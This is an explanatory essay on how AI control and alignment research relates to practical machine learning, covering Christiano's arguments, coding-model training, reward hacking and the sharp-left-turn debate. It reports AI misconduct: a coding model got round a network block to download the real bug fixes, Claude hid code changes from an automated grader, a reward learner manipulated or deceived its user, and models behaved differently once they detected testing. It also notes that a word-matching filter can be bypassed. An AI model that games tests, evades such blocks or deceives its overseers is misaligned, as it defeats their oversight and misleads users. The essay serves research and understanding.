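# How research on controlling AI relates to machine learning in practice

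## What AI control research is and how AI systems are built today

AI control, which most researchers now call alignment, is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. The definition comes from *Scalable AI control*, an essay that Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in the mid-2010s. Christiano and some others argued that researchers should study the problem in existing systems, meaning AI systems that people can build and test while the research is going on. They expected this to keep the work close to ordinary machine learning.

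A failure counts as a failure of control only if the AI system was able to do the task. A coding assistant that cannot find a bug fails for lack of skill. It is a failure of control if the assistant could have fixed the bug but deleted the failing test instead.

Christiano also described the problem as a gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. Control research tries to make this gap as small as possible. One of his examples is a system that learns from rewards the user gives by pressing a button. When the user asks for a party plan, the system earns its reward with a plan that looks good, and a user who knows less about parties than the system does cannot tell whether the plan is actually good. If the system's income depended on the party instead, it would use its full skill to make the party as profitable as possible, so the same skill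 would serve profit better than it serves the user.

One could object that human values may be harder to satisfy than profit, so a gap would exist however well anyone controlled the system. Christiano accepted this and proposed comparing systems on intermediate goals that almost any set of values shares, such as staying physically secure. He saw no gap in the systems of the day, but he worried that developers might get very good at building systems that pursue explicit feedback or a simple formula, and that human values might fit neither.

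### From "control problem" to "alignment"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "control problem" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes his definition of it as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across very many fields. He treated the control problem as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to act in your interest. A summary of the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes two such problems. The sponsors of an AI project have to keep their engineers in line, which is a familiar problem, and humans have to keep the AI in line, which is the control problem. Agar, also a philosopher, thought Bostrom exaggerated the difficulty and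 expected ordinary progress in AI to solve it.

In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the term "value alignment" instead and did not tie it to superintelligence. In remarks that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, he argued that people would have to solve the problem for practical reasons even in fairly unintelligent systems, once those systems worked among humans.

Christiano kept using the term "control" for a while. A grant from the non-profit Future of Life Institute supported *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which had about forty essays by February 2016. That November, Christiano's *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016) ordered the terms by breadth, with safety the widest and value alignment the narrowest. By April 2018 he had switched to "alignment", which he defined in his own way. He called an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to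 do what that person wants, even if it misunderstands or fails. Many people use the word more loosely, for roughly what Christiano had first called control. Since 2023, "AI control" has also meant safeguards intended to hold even if a model works against its overseers. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses the term in a sense close to this. Here the term has its older, broader sense.

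### How developers build a coding assistant

Leading AI systems are built in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, divides the process into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. A coding assistant is a useful example, partly because anyone can check much of its work by running the code. Developers keep much of the process private, but the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

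Engineers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous collection of documents. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The Qwen Team took a general model that was already pretrained and continued training it on trillions more tokens, including code in 370 programming languages and large numbers of pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to a project for others to review. A model at this point can continue a program plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Human judgement has entered only indirectly, through the people who wrote and reviewed the code and the developers who chose what to keep. The Qwen Team kept the share of machine-written data small, reasoning that too much of it can make a model good at a few tasks and less adaptable elsewhere.

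The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good work. The Qwen Team's examples included step-by-step records of agents finishing coding tasks. A separate model acted as a user and ran the code in candidate answers so that the team could discard whatever failed. A judging model then ranked competing answers against a checklist that covered accuracy, usefulness and style. Human judgement shaped the checklist and the choice of sources, while models did the grading. Other developers write down more of their aims. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), the later training of its Claude models aims for behaviour that fits the values in a written "constitution".

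Imitation limits how well a system can perform. Christiano's essay gives the example of a car that copies a human driver. However good the learning method is, the car also copies the few hundred milliseconds the human takes to react to brake lights.

Reinforcement learning gets past that ceiling by scoring the model's attempts at a task and making the behaviour that scored well more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of outputs. This is useful because people can often judge an answer more easily than they can write one, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?*. For code, developers can automate much of the scoring by checking whether a program passes its tests. The Qwen Team made about 800,000 practice tasks, largely by planting bugs in working software, and kept a bug only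 if it made existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again. For shorter tasks, models also wrote the tests, and the team kept the tests on which independently generated solutions agreed.

That leaves humans very little to decide about any single task. By contrast, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open-weight model on only 1,700 tasks, all built by experts. They graded its attempts with tests and checking programs hidden from the model.

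Before release, developers test the model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out in September 2026, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that was not done. Another test drew on training exercises in which Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass. Anthropic gave its models records of those sessions and asked them to summarise the work, without mentioning the changes in the request. Sonnet 5.5 disclosed them 96.2% of the time. This figure does not measure how often the model hides such changes itself. People decide what to test for and where to set the thresholds, and the company decides whether to release the model.

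Developers then build the model into a product by surrounding it with scaffolding, software that lets it read files, run commands and search the web. The result is an agent. The user describes a task, and the system plans, edits, runs the tests and tries again. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Users can approve the agent's steps one at a time, and they approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that on most paid plans the agent would by default no longer ask for approval at every step. Anthropic took the number as a sign that approval can become a habit. It also acknowledged that most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% figure alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading the requests. With fewer approvals, users exercise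 more of their judgement when they write the request and review the finished code.

Developers can use what they learn from monitoring a model to train it further. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with a built-in agent named Composer, explained in March 2026 how it turns users' reactions into rewards and retrains the model on them. A programmer who deletes a bad edit therefore helps train the next version, probably without thinking of it that way. One round takes about five hours. In a live comparison of versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after such training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

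### Proxies, reward hacking and distribution shift

An objective is what the developers want, and a proxy is the measurable substitute that training rewards. For a coding assistant, the objective is software that does what the user needs, and the usual proxy is passing tests. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts customers by surname, and the tests contain five plain English names. A function that puts Ångström in the wrong place would still pass. Mehta and colleagues describe failures of this sort as common. In their account, agents build most of a feature but drop a requirement, or test only the cases their own code already handles. Better tests bring the proxy closer to the objective, though training still doesn't reward meeting a requirement that nobody thought to test. The repository tasks from Mehta and colleagues include both tests that the unrepaired program fails and tests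 of existing behaviour, so an agent cannot score by fixing one feature and breaking another.

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it as one of five practical research problems, and the Qwen Team encountered it ten years later. Many of the team's training tasks came from bugs that programmers had already fixed on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, so the correct answers were online. The team disconnected each practice copy of the code from its original and removed the later history. As the model became more capable during training, it began to retrieve the real fixes by reconnecting the copies to GitHub or downloading the history with ordinary web commands.

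The team left the network on because an agent needs it for legitimate work such as installing software, but blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a word like "git" or "curl". The system also told the agent what it had done wrong. Team members then read through records of the agent's work and found the hacking effectively gone. This finding rests on the developers' own inspection, and a rule that matches words will miss a route that avoids them. The rule is probably not scalable by Christiano's standard, which requires a method to keep working as well or better when AI systems become more capable. A more capable model had already got around one set of protections.

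Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was trained on. The Qwen Team tested ten models on the different command formats of five coding tools. GLM-4.7, another Chinese model, followed the format 100% of the time in one tool and 0% in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranged from 14% to 84%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which the team had trained on many formats, stayed between 83% and 98%. The test was the team's own, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a slightly better average than the team's model. Distribution shift does not always hurt performance. Mehta and colleagues' model improved on sets of tasks that appeared only after they had collected their training data.

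Badly formatted commands are a nuisance, but control researchers worry more that a model might behave well in testing and then differently in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly tell the two settings apart.

### Three questions for the evidence

The case for studying control in existing systems raises three questions. Do ideas pass between control researchers and the people who build assistants like these? Do problems solved in existing systems give later researchers models and ideas to work with? Do such links help the field make progress and earn credibility with other scientists? A yes to one does not settle the others, since developers could adopt a method in every product and learn nothing from it about stronger systems.

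Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Theory can show which lessons should carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, given certain assumptions, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold. Case histories follow a method from a research paper into products, so they overrepresent methods that reached products. A controlled experiment can isolate a cause, but only in a setting that the experimenters arranged. Observation of deployed systems shows what happens with real users and real money, as far as developers disclose it. Surveys show what people think of the work, and publication counts show how much of it they do, though the counts depend on how the field is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would define it broadly enough to include research on bias and privacy, which many safety researchers treat as marginal or leave out.

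## The argument for studying control in existing systems

Christiano argued for working with existing systems in essays written between 2014 and 2016. In *Scalable AI control* he guessed that doing nothing special would be enough, because by the time people could build AI systems that do anything much at all, they would have learned to build ones that do what they want. He wanted to do work that would help if this guess was wrong. He compared this to thinking up safety features for a car company's 2018 model. The company can only include precautions that somebody has thought of, so this work is useful even if everyone expects the car to include every reasonable precaution.

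### What existing systems offer a researcher

In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano briefly gives his reasons for studying control in existing systems. Researchers can experiment on existing techniques and understand them much better than techniques not yet invented. The work will also be especially relevant if control becomes important surprisingly soon, because new techniques would have little time to replace the current ones.

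Understanding existing systems better helps researchers settle disagreements. Two researchers who disagree about whether a future AI system would deceive its user may be imagining different machines, in which case neither can show that the other is wrong. If they discuss a particular reinforcement learner instead, they can write down what earns it reward and ask which behaviour would earn the most. They still have to extrapolate to stronger systems, but Christiano thought people would find it easier to agree on which extrapolations are reasonable. He called existing capabilities "an extremely precise and internally detailed model system", a term biologists use for an organism, such as the fruit fly, that many laboratories study so that each can use the others' findings. Control researchers could similarly hope to build on earlier groups' code, measurements and failures.

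Christiano and others also expected such work to connect control research with ordinary machine learning. The 2014 version of *The steering problem* gives the example of inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique that infers what people want from what they do. Christiano pointed out that, for control, the technique would have to work when the learner is much better informed and more capable than the person it is learning from. It would also need a better account of people's mistakes, and it would have to infer goals that remain acceptable when a machine pursues them in an unfamiliar way. Machine learning researchers can recognise and work on these problems without having any opinion about superintelligence.

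In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues made an early attempt to connect AI control research to machine learning practice by presenting AI accidents as a set of practical research problems. They grouped the problems by origin, and one group came from a wrong objective function. Christiano was a coauthor, and the others worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford. People who built AI systems were therefore willing to put their names to control problems, though this isn't evidence that anyone changed how they built a product.

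Some people also hoped that concrete research would strengthen the field. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, thought some early research might be necessary to make the subject academically credible, which would attract many more researchers later. He also thought a movement would struggle to survive if its work stayed too abstract for long. One reader replied that a field attracts people who like what it already does, whether that is concrete research or talking about research.

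This argument depends on existing systems containing a part of the control problem worth solving. A part can be tractable because it is the easy one, and a field that rewards measurable progress may then spend years on it. The field would still produce experiments and code and gain academic credibility, so its researchers could think it was doing well. Christiano responded by setting a condition on which solutions should count, but he also had to explain why anyone should start so early.

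### Starting early or waiting

Ord's essay mostly argued for waiting. It discussed existential risks in general, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, with AI as the main example. People see distant threats poorly, which Ord called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different part of AI was the dangerous one, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Experts in a survey he cited gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and leading researchers gave 2050. Ord therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. He found it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

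Ord made an exception for work whose stages have to happen in order, such as building a skyscraper storey by storey. He was least certain about this factor, and the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Christiano gave it more weight in *The steering problem*. He argued that adding researchers does little to speed up progress at large scales, so a few people working for a long time may be more efficient than many who start later. He also estimated that basic AI research was three to four orders of magnitude larger than research directly relevant to his problem, so a newcomer to such a small field could expect to make rapid progress.

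These are good reasons to start early, but they apply just as well to abstract theory. The case for studying existing systems depends more on the possibility that powerful AI arrives soon.

In November 2016 Christiano described a version of that possibility as "prosaic" AI, highly capable AI built by extending known techniques, with no new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build it at more than 10%. He also roughly guessed that an hour of alignment research would be perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AI came later, because an extra hour adds less when other people have done more work on the problem.

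Combining the two figures is only an illustration, because the 10% was about how AI would be built and the factor of ten was about when. Suppose there is a 10% chance of prosaic AI soon and a 90% chance of something else, and research hours are worth ten times as much in the first case. The first case has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and the second has a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the first carries 1.0 / 1.9, or about 53%, of the total weight even though it is less likely. In general, if the first case has probability *p* and research hours are worth *k* times as much in it, its share is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

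| Chance of prosaic AI soon | Hours worth 3 times as much | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 77% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% | 88% |

When the unlikely case has a 10% chance, work on the two cases has equal expected value if an hour is worth nine times as much in the unlikely one. Christiano's factor of ten therefore only slightly favors the unlikely case. With a factor of three, that case still accounts for 25% of the total expected value, which is a lot for something that will probably not happen.

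Readers of Ord's essay had already argued about whether early hours of research deserve extra weight. One thought they do because early researchers do a larger fraction of the total work. Another replied that the effects should cancel out, because people who solve the easy problems first leave only harder ones for everyone else. This reply is much weaker if AI comes soon, because later researchers would not get the chance to solve the easy problems themselves. The second reader accepted something close to this, agreeing that people should work faster if AI could arrive before most of the safety research is done.

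The calculation also can't yet show how to divide the work, because research aimed at one case may be useful in the other. Suppose research on existing systems keeps 30% of its value if AI turns out differently. An hour of it is then worth 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27. An hour of general theory that worked equally well in both cases would be worth 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9. A theorist can therefore accept every number in the table and still prefer theory. Someone who disagrees has to think that general theory is less general than it looks, or that an hour spent on existing systems produces more progress. Christiano believed something like both. He expected any advanced AI to use many of the techniques that prosaic AI would use, and he thought a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for researchers who were sure that at least one qualitative change was coming. Other researchers expect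 stronger systems to differ in kind, which would lower the 30%.

Christiano also argued against waiting by considering how much a researcher loses by not knowing the details of future systems. Suppose there are three possible designs, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each needs a completely different control method. A researcher who works only on the most likely design has a 50% chance of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance would raise that chance to 100%, which is twice as good. In general, knowing the design multiplies the chance of doing useful work by at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. Christiano thought that few of the unknown details would matter this much, and that the most important ones were large choices of architecture, which have few options. The argument is weaker if there are many possible designs, or if the true design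 is one that nobody has listed.

He tried to check this against history. He thought that someone in 1990 who was forced to write down a concrete way human-level AI might work could easily have given a 10% to 20% chance to the group of techniques he was now calling prosaic. But he made this estimate in 2016, when neural networks were already succeeding, and it is hard to ignore that success when imagining what seemed likely in 1990. A fairer test would also count the approaches that looked equally promising in 1990 and later failed.

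Some researchers rejected the whole project for a different reason. Christiano reported that several people, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, thought that nobody could align prosaic AI and that people needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence first. He replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since this requires ruling out every possible approach, and that no existing argument came close. He added that a convincing demonstration that prosaic AI cannot be aligned would be extremely valuable. It would mean that researchers could not work out how to align prosaic AI after building it, so developers and governments would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

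### The condition that solutions should scale

To avoid easy but irrelevant problems, Christiano looked only for scalable methods. Two methods that would have been good enough in 2015 fail this requirement in different ways.

One method is to train a party-planning system with a reward button, which the user presses when they judge a plan to be good. This works with a weak learner but fails once the learner knows more about parties than the user does. Even if the user is a good judge of parties, the training signal comes from the button, and planning a good party is only one way to get someone to press it. A capable enough learner could also manipulate, deceive or threaten the user.

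The developers could add protections each time the learner found a new trick. Christiano did not count this as scaling, because somebody has to keep inventing protections at least as fast as the learners improve.

A car that copies a human driver will not threaten anybody, but it also copies the driver's slow reactions. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers nine metres before it starts to brake. A system trained instead to reach its destination quickly and smoothly without crashing could brake at once. As AI improves, the performance gap between the two systems grows.

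Control in Christiano's sense includes making full use of a system's abilities, so the imitator's wasted ability counts as a failure of control, even though the car does what its designers trained it to do. Waste also matters when systems compete, because people will be tempted to use an uncontrollable system if it is much better than the controllable one.

Having a human make all the important decisions runs into the same difficulty. In *The steering problem*, Christiano accepted this remedy for limited systems but gave several cases where it stops working. A million people cannot check the decisions of a trillion machines, and engineers cannot approve individual Google searches without making users wait. A physics undergraduate overseeing a team of world-class physicists may not follow their reasoning even with plenty of time. Organisations that insisted on human oversight would become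 slower and more expensive than those that did without it, unless all of them agreed to accept the delay and expense.

To test whether a control method is scalable, one has to decide what kind of progress in AI it should keep working through. Christiano noted that AI does not advance along a single scale of capability, and suggested starting with simple, foreseeable improvements such as faster computers, better optimisation and richer models. For reinforcement learning, the extreme case is a system that always chooses the output with the highest possible reward. A control method that would go wrong with such a system relies on the learner being too weak to find that output. Christiano credited MIRI with this way of thinking and considered it a great part of the institute's approach.

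The extreme case assumes that reinforcement learning stays dominant and that nobody gets better at designing rewards. Christiano called the first assumption "plausible though unlikely" and the second implausible. He made them anyway because he wanted to find research problems, not predict the future. Assuming that reward design never improves lets a researcher see which improvements are necessary.

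He thought a method would be great even if it made future systems 1% harder to deploy or needed a fixed amount of work for each new application. He objected to methods that would scale only if future researchers had an insight that nobody has had yet.

Others took up the party planner's first problem under various names. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, followed Christiano in calling it "informed oversight". She proposed training a system to produce a report along with each output, such as a story, to help an overseer evaluate it. Almost a decade after Christiano's essay, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still listed scalable oversight, which it described as techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, as an open research area. The problem's persistence is some evidence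 that the scalability condition picks out problems that do not go away as AI improves, but it could also mean that researchers have made little progress.

The condition means that the argument still depends on theory. An experiment on an existing system can show that a method fails, but it cannot show by itself that the method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet. That also requires a theory about what changes as systems improve. Christiano wanted theory about particular systems that people could build and examine, rather than experiments in place of theory.

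### Other ways to choose problems

Christiano discussed several alternatives to his own approach and was quite sympathetic to most of them.

A researcher can start with a long-term vision of how people might keep advanced AI aligned with human interests, as MIRI did, and then work on the problems that stand in the way. Christiano objected that the case for such an agenda depends mostly on the vision. Most of the researchers he knew who objected to MIRI's agenda found its vision implausible, and there were no agreed rules for deciding whether they were right. MIRI could solve every problem on its list without persuading them. He admitted that this criticism was a little unfair, because pursuing a vision is also a way to find out whether it is feasible.

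*The steering problem* was Christiano's earlier attempt to state the whole problem precisely without predicting how AI would work. It supposes a box that performs some mental task as well as a particular human, called Hugh. People can use the box but can't look inside it. The problem is to write a program that uses such boxes and is as useful as Hugh would be if he wanted to help.

One box might answer yes-or-no questions with probabilities that are never predictably worse than Hugh's. Another might learn from labelled examples as well as he does on average, and a third might earn as much reward as he would in the same situation. The program is considered as useful as Hugh for some goal if anyone running a project that relies on him can efficiently replace him with the program, without making the project much slower or more expensive or causing significant new side effects.

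It's not obvious how to do this even with very powerful boxes. Christiano asked how an AI system should run an academic conference. Its designers could try to write down everything that makes a conference good, but there is too much to specify. They could have the system imitate successful organisers, but then it would do no better than those organisers. Or they could tell it to maximise the attendees' satisfaction. They would then need a very expensive survey, because a cheap one would get them a conference designed to score well on it. A human organiser who cares about the conference avoids these problems. Christiano did not immediately see how to solve the problem even with a box that had unlimited computing power.

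After working on the problem, he reported in *The state of the steering problem* that it seemed much easier than he had expected. He had a reasonable candidate solution for a box that answers questions, although it was hard to test and depended on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. For reinforcement learners he had something "superficially plausible" and little idea whether it would work. If it did, he thought, it would imply a solution under essentially any other reasonable assumptions. This helps to explain why he moved towards existing systems. His best solution was hard to test and was for an ability nobody had, while reinforcement learning, which people did have, was the harder case.

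He still recommended the steering problem as a question to think about, but he considered it imprecise, and the abilities in the imaginary boxes might not match the ones that developers eventually produced. With existing systems, a researcher can examine the abilities directly.

The remaining alternatives use present-day problems as models of future ones. A researcher could look for hard cases, where an AI system already outperforms humans and humans cannot easily judge its work. Christiano liked this idea and doubted that it would differ much from his own. Its advantage is that the problems certainly exist, so researchers can start work without first accepting an argument about the future. However, failures in existing systems did not do much harm, and developers could usually fix them with ad hoc measures. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later made a well-known proposal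 of this kind for language models.

Another option is to work on subproblems that a full solution will probably need to solve. For example, if future systems will have to learn human values, researchers can study value learning today, since nobody is very good at it. Christiano thought this approach had the same strengths and weaknesses as a long-term vision. Researchers still have to guess what the full solution will contain.

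Finally, researchers can build an analogy that is harder than today's control problem. Christiano described a game for two AI systems: a reinforcement learner that has trouble communicating its goal, and an assistant with far more computing power. The researcher has to design the assistant so that the learner does nearly as well as if it had the assistant's resources. The learner stands in for the human, so researchers can study an assistant much more powerful than its user before any such assistant exists for people.

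Such a game may have solutions that don't work in reality. For example, the learner could pass its reward signal directly to the assistant, which could then maximise it with standard methods, but people have no such signal to pass. A game between two weak systems will also miss any difficulties that depend on how capable the assistant is in absolute terms. The game may also add difficulties that don't exist in reality, such as building a learner that behaves enough like a human, which could take years when real humans are already available. Christiano thought there was a good chance that problems like these would be fatal to the approach, but he also thought it might prove more promising than his own.

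### How the assumptions turned out

The most important assumption was that powerful AI might grow out of known techniques, and it did. Christiano had not always expected this. In the forum post that introduced *The steering problem*, he called it "very improbable" that deep learning architectures could yield human-level AI. By late 2016 he gave prosaic AI a chance of more than 10%. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks pretrained on huge amounts of data and improved with reinforcement learning. Most of them use the transformer, a network design that appeared only in 2017. But the transformer can hardly be called a new theory of intelligence, and Christiano expected control methods to depend only weakly on this kind of architecture. Researchers who studied neural networks and reinforcement learning in 2016 were therefore working on the right family of systems.

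A second piece of advice was less successful. In the mid-2010s, most successful machine learning relied on explicit feedback, such as human labels for images. Many researchers expected unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels, to become more important. Some hoped it would also help with control, because if a system learned the concepts humans use, people could state their goals in those concepts instead of approximating them with a reward.

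In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano advised control researchers not to count on unsupervised learning to avoid the errors in human labels. His example was a system that learns to recognise which scenes contain humans. If it trains on human labels, a better system will converge on those labels, including the mistaken ones. Christiano thought nobody knew enough to assume that an unsupervised system would learn which scenes *really* contain humans and correctly classify those the labellers got wrong. He was even less willing to assume this for messy concepts such as "good".

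The AI researchers he talked to were more optimistic. They expected users to be able to give instructions in ordinary language that systems would understand and carry out. He called this a very reasonable hypothesis but was not persuaded that it was much more likely than not.

The researchers were right about the instructions. Pretraining a language model is a form of unsupervised learning, since the model learns to predict unlabelled text. With some further training, the model can write a program from a request in plain English. A user who wants customers sorted by surname does not have to define "surname" or design a reward for sorting.

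Christiano's advice looks better in light of how developers get this behaviour. He suggested that future systems might use unsupervised learning to build useful representations and then need supervised fine-tuning to extract useful behaviour from them, and he gave this as a reason why control techniques based on reinforcement learning could stay relevant. This fairly describes how the Qwen Team built its coding model. He also said that the best available model of future unsupervised learning was probably current unsupervised learning, which amounted to good prediction. Next-token prediction fits that description well, but he underestimated how much prediction alone would do to make human concepts usable.

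The Qwen Team's model could follow a request to fix a bug, but during reinforcement learning its score depended on passing tests, and it began to download other people's fixes. Better language understanding had made it much easier to tell the system what to do, but, as with the reward button, training could still reward something else.

The record therefore supports Christiano's argument better as a policy of working with whatever systems exist than as a bet on the techniques of 2015. The bet was partly wrong, and a researcher who took the advice literally could have spent years on ways to convey goals without learned concepts. But the policy left room for correction. Christiano told researchers to watch unsupervised learning and adjust as they learned more, and anyone who did so would have moved to language models once those became available. A researcher who keeps moving to new systems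 may also leave earlier results behind, however, so the policy can succeed even if the early work is of little use later.

---

*Note for the editor, not part of the section: I left out S3, "A possible stance for AI control research". The researcher's note says a tool marked the essay as not to be used and asks you to decide, and I found no decision. The section therefore lacks that essay's lists of reasons and its weighing of them, the "clearer model and inspiration" passage, and the expert-systems rebuttal and reply. I can add them if you clear the source.*

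## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones

The main theoretical objection to studying control in existing systems is that a method could pass every test on weak systems and then fail on a system so capable that nobody can undo the damage. Until then, the research would have looked like steady progress. Christiano's scalability condition does not answer this objection, because researchers still need a way to tell in advance whether a method meets the condition.

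### The sharp left turn

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, described how such a failure might happen and called it a "sharp left turn". He guessed that an AI system would at some point start to generalise far beyond its training. It could then become dangerously capable in fields such as physics and bioengineering, even though no one had trained it for its most impressive feats. Its good behaviour would turn out to be shallow and would not generalise along with its abilities.

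Soares's main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced brains that could also design rockets. But humans did not come to care about leaving descendants as such. They wanted things like food and sex, which used to lead to descendants, and once they were capable enough they invented contraception. Soares also had a reason to expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals. An agent with false beliefs will see its plans fail and so has a chance to correct those beliefs, but the world provides no similar correction for wrong goals.

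*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts more weight on irreversibility. It argues that engineers can only practise on systems too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work on systems strong enough to do so. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach to repair if something goes wrong in space.

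*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI system could go rogue and succeed. Developers can't safely let a system try this and then correct it, so they have to train it on safe inputs and hope that the good behaviour carries over.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. A trained model's failure rate in real use can exceed its failure rate in tests by at most 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of inputs that the best possible classifier would correctly label as test or real, given an even mix of both. If the classifier can only guess, *a* is 50% and the two failure rates are equal. If it is right 60% of the time, failures could be 20 percentage points more common in use. At 95% the limit is 90 points, so the tests guarantee almost nothing about failures in use.

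Ordinary distribution shift rarely comes close to these limits, because a model's failures don't usually fall on exactly the inputs that the tests left out. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of testing could come very close. Small gaps also matter if people cannot undo a failure. With a classifier that is right 50.05% of the time, there could still be one extra failure in every thousand decisions.

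### What would count against the objection

One premise is that abilities will grow too quickly for researchers to study each stage. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. This shows that progress through the human range can be fast, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. It would count against the premise if broad abilities improved gradually enough for researchers to examine each generation before the next arrived.

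Another premise is that good behaviour generalises less well than ability. This premise would be less plausible if more capable models also behaved better, especially on tasks unlike their training. There is some evidence of this. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications. But it concludes that the improvement is too small given the higher stakes.

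Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has a similar mix of views. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. He thought that choosing between the values Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would hold after ideal reflection and those of a median human would be close, and that he would probably pick Claude.

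Others are more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

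The objection also assumes that people cannot tell a system with good goals from one that is only behaving well for now. It would be evidence against this assumption if researchers could use a tool that examines a model's internals to correctly predict misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. The predictions would have to come before anyone saw the misbehaviour, since it is much easier to find an explanation afterwards.

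The last premise is that a failure of alignment can't be undone. Optimists reply that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, as engineers do when a bridge falls. The clearest evidence for their view would be a system that had a real chance to seize control, tried, and lost to people who then corrected it, but that experiment would be too dangerous to run.

Good test results on today's models therefore can't settle the argument, because Soares and the optimists both expect them. This is also a weakness in the objection, since a theory that fits every result before the catastrophe gets little support from any of them. Partial failures are more useful evidence. If systems misbehave in small ways before they can misbehave in large ones, researchers can study those failures and practise on them, even if they have only one chance to succeed with a dangerous system.

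### Christiano and MIRI on opaque systems

Christiano and MIRI had already disagreed for years about whether anyone could align a system built from opaque learned parts, but they agreed on much of the danger. Both thought that a highly capable system picked at random would have goals very different from people's, and would probably gather resources and deceive its operators to achieve those goals. They also thought that patching one failure would usually just lead to another.

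MIRI's researchers wanted to understand intelligence well enough to design an agent on purpose. A chess program that uses minimax, for example, picks the move that leaves it best off if its opponent makes the best reply. People understand why this is a sensible way to plan, so they can explain why the program makes a given move. A neural network comes with no such explanation. Someone could train one to guess which mathematical statements are true and still not know how to reason about statements that nobody has proved. On this view, mainstream research could make AI much more capable while people learn little about the parts of intelligence that confuse them.

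Christiano expected good reasoning to be messy, more like biology than an elegant formula. The success of deep learning suggests that AI systems acquire good rules of reasoning most effectively by learning them. He also thought that safety researchers, a small share of the field, were unlikely to design a better system than everyone else. He thought it would be better to find a general way to turn whatever techniques worked best into aligned systems, with little loss of capability.

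Christiano was also optimistic because he believed that almost every technical problem is either solvable or unsolvable for a good reason that people can find. The statistical limit above is one such reason, since without more information, no method can tell a model that will generalise to clearly different inputs from one that won't. His strategy was to keep proposing solutions and looking for obstacles that would rule out whole classes of them. Finding a fundamental obstacle to aligning learned systems would have given him less reason for hope, and many years with neither a solution nor an obstacle would be evidence against his belief about technical problems.

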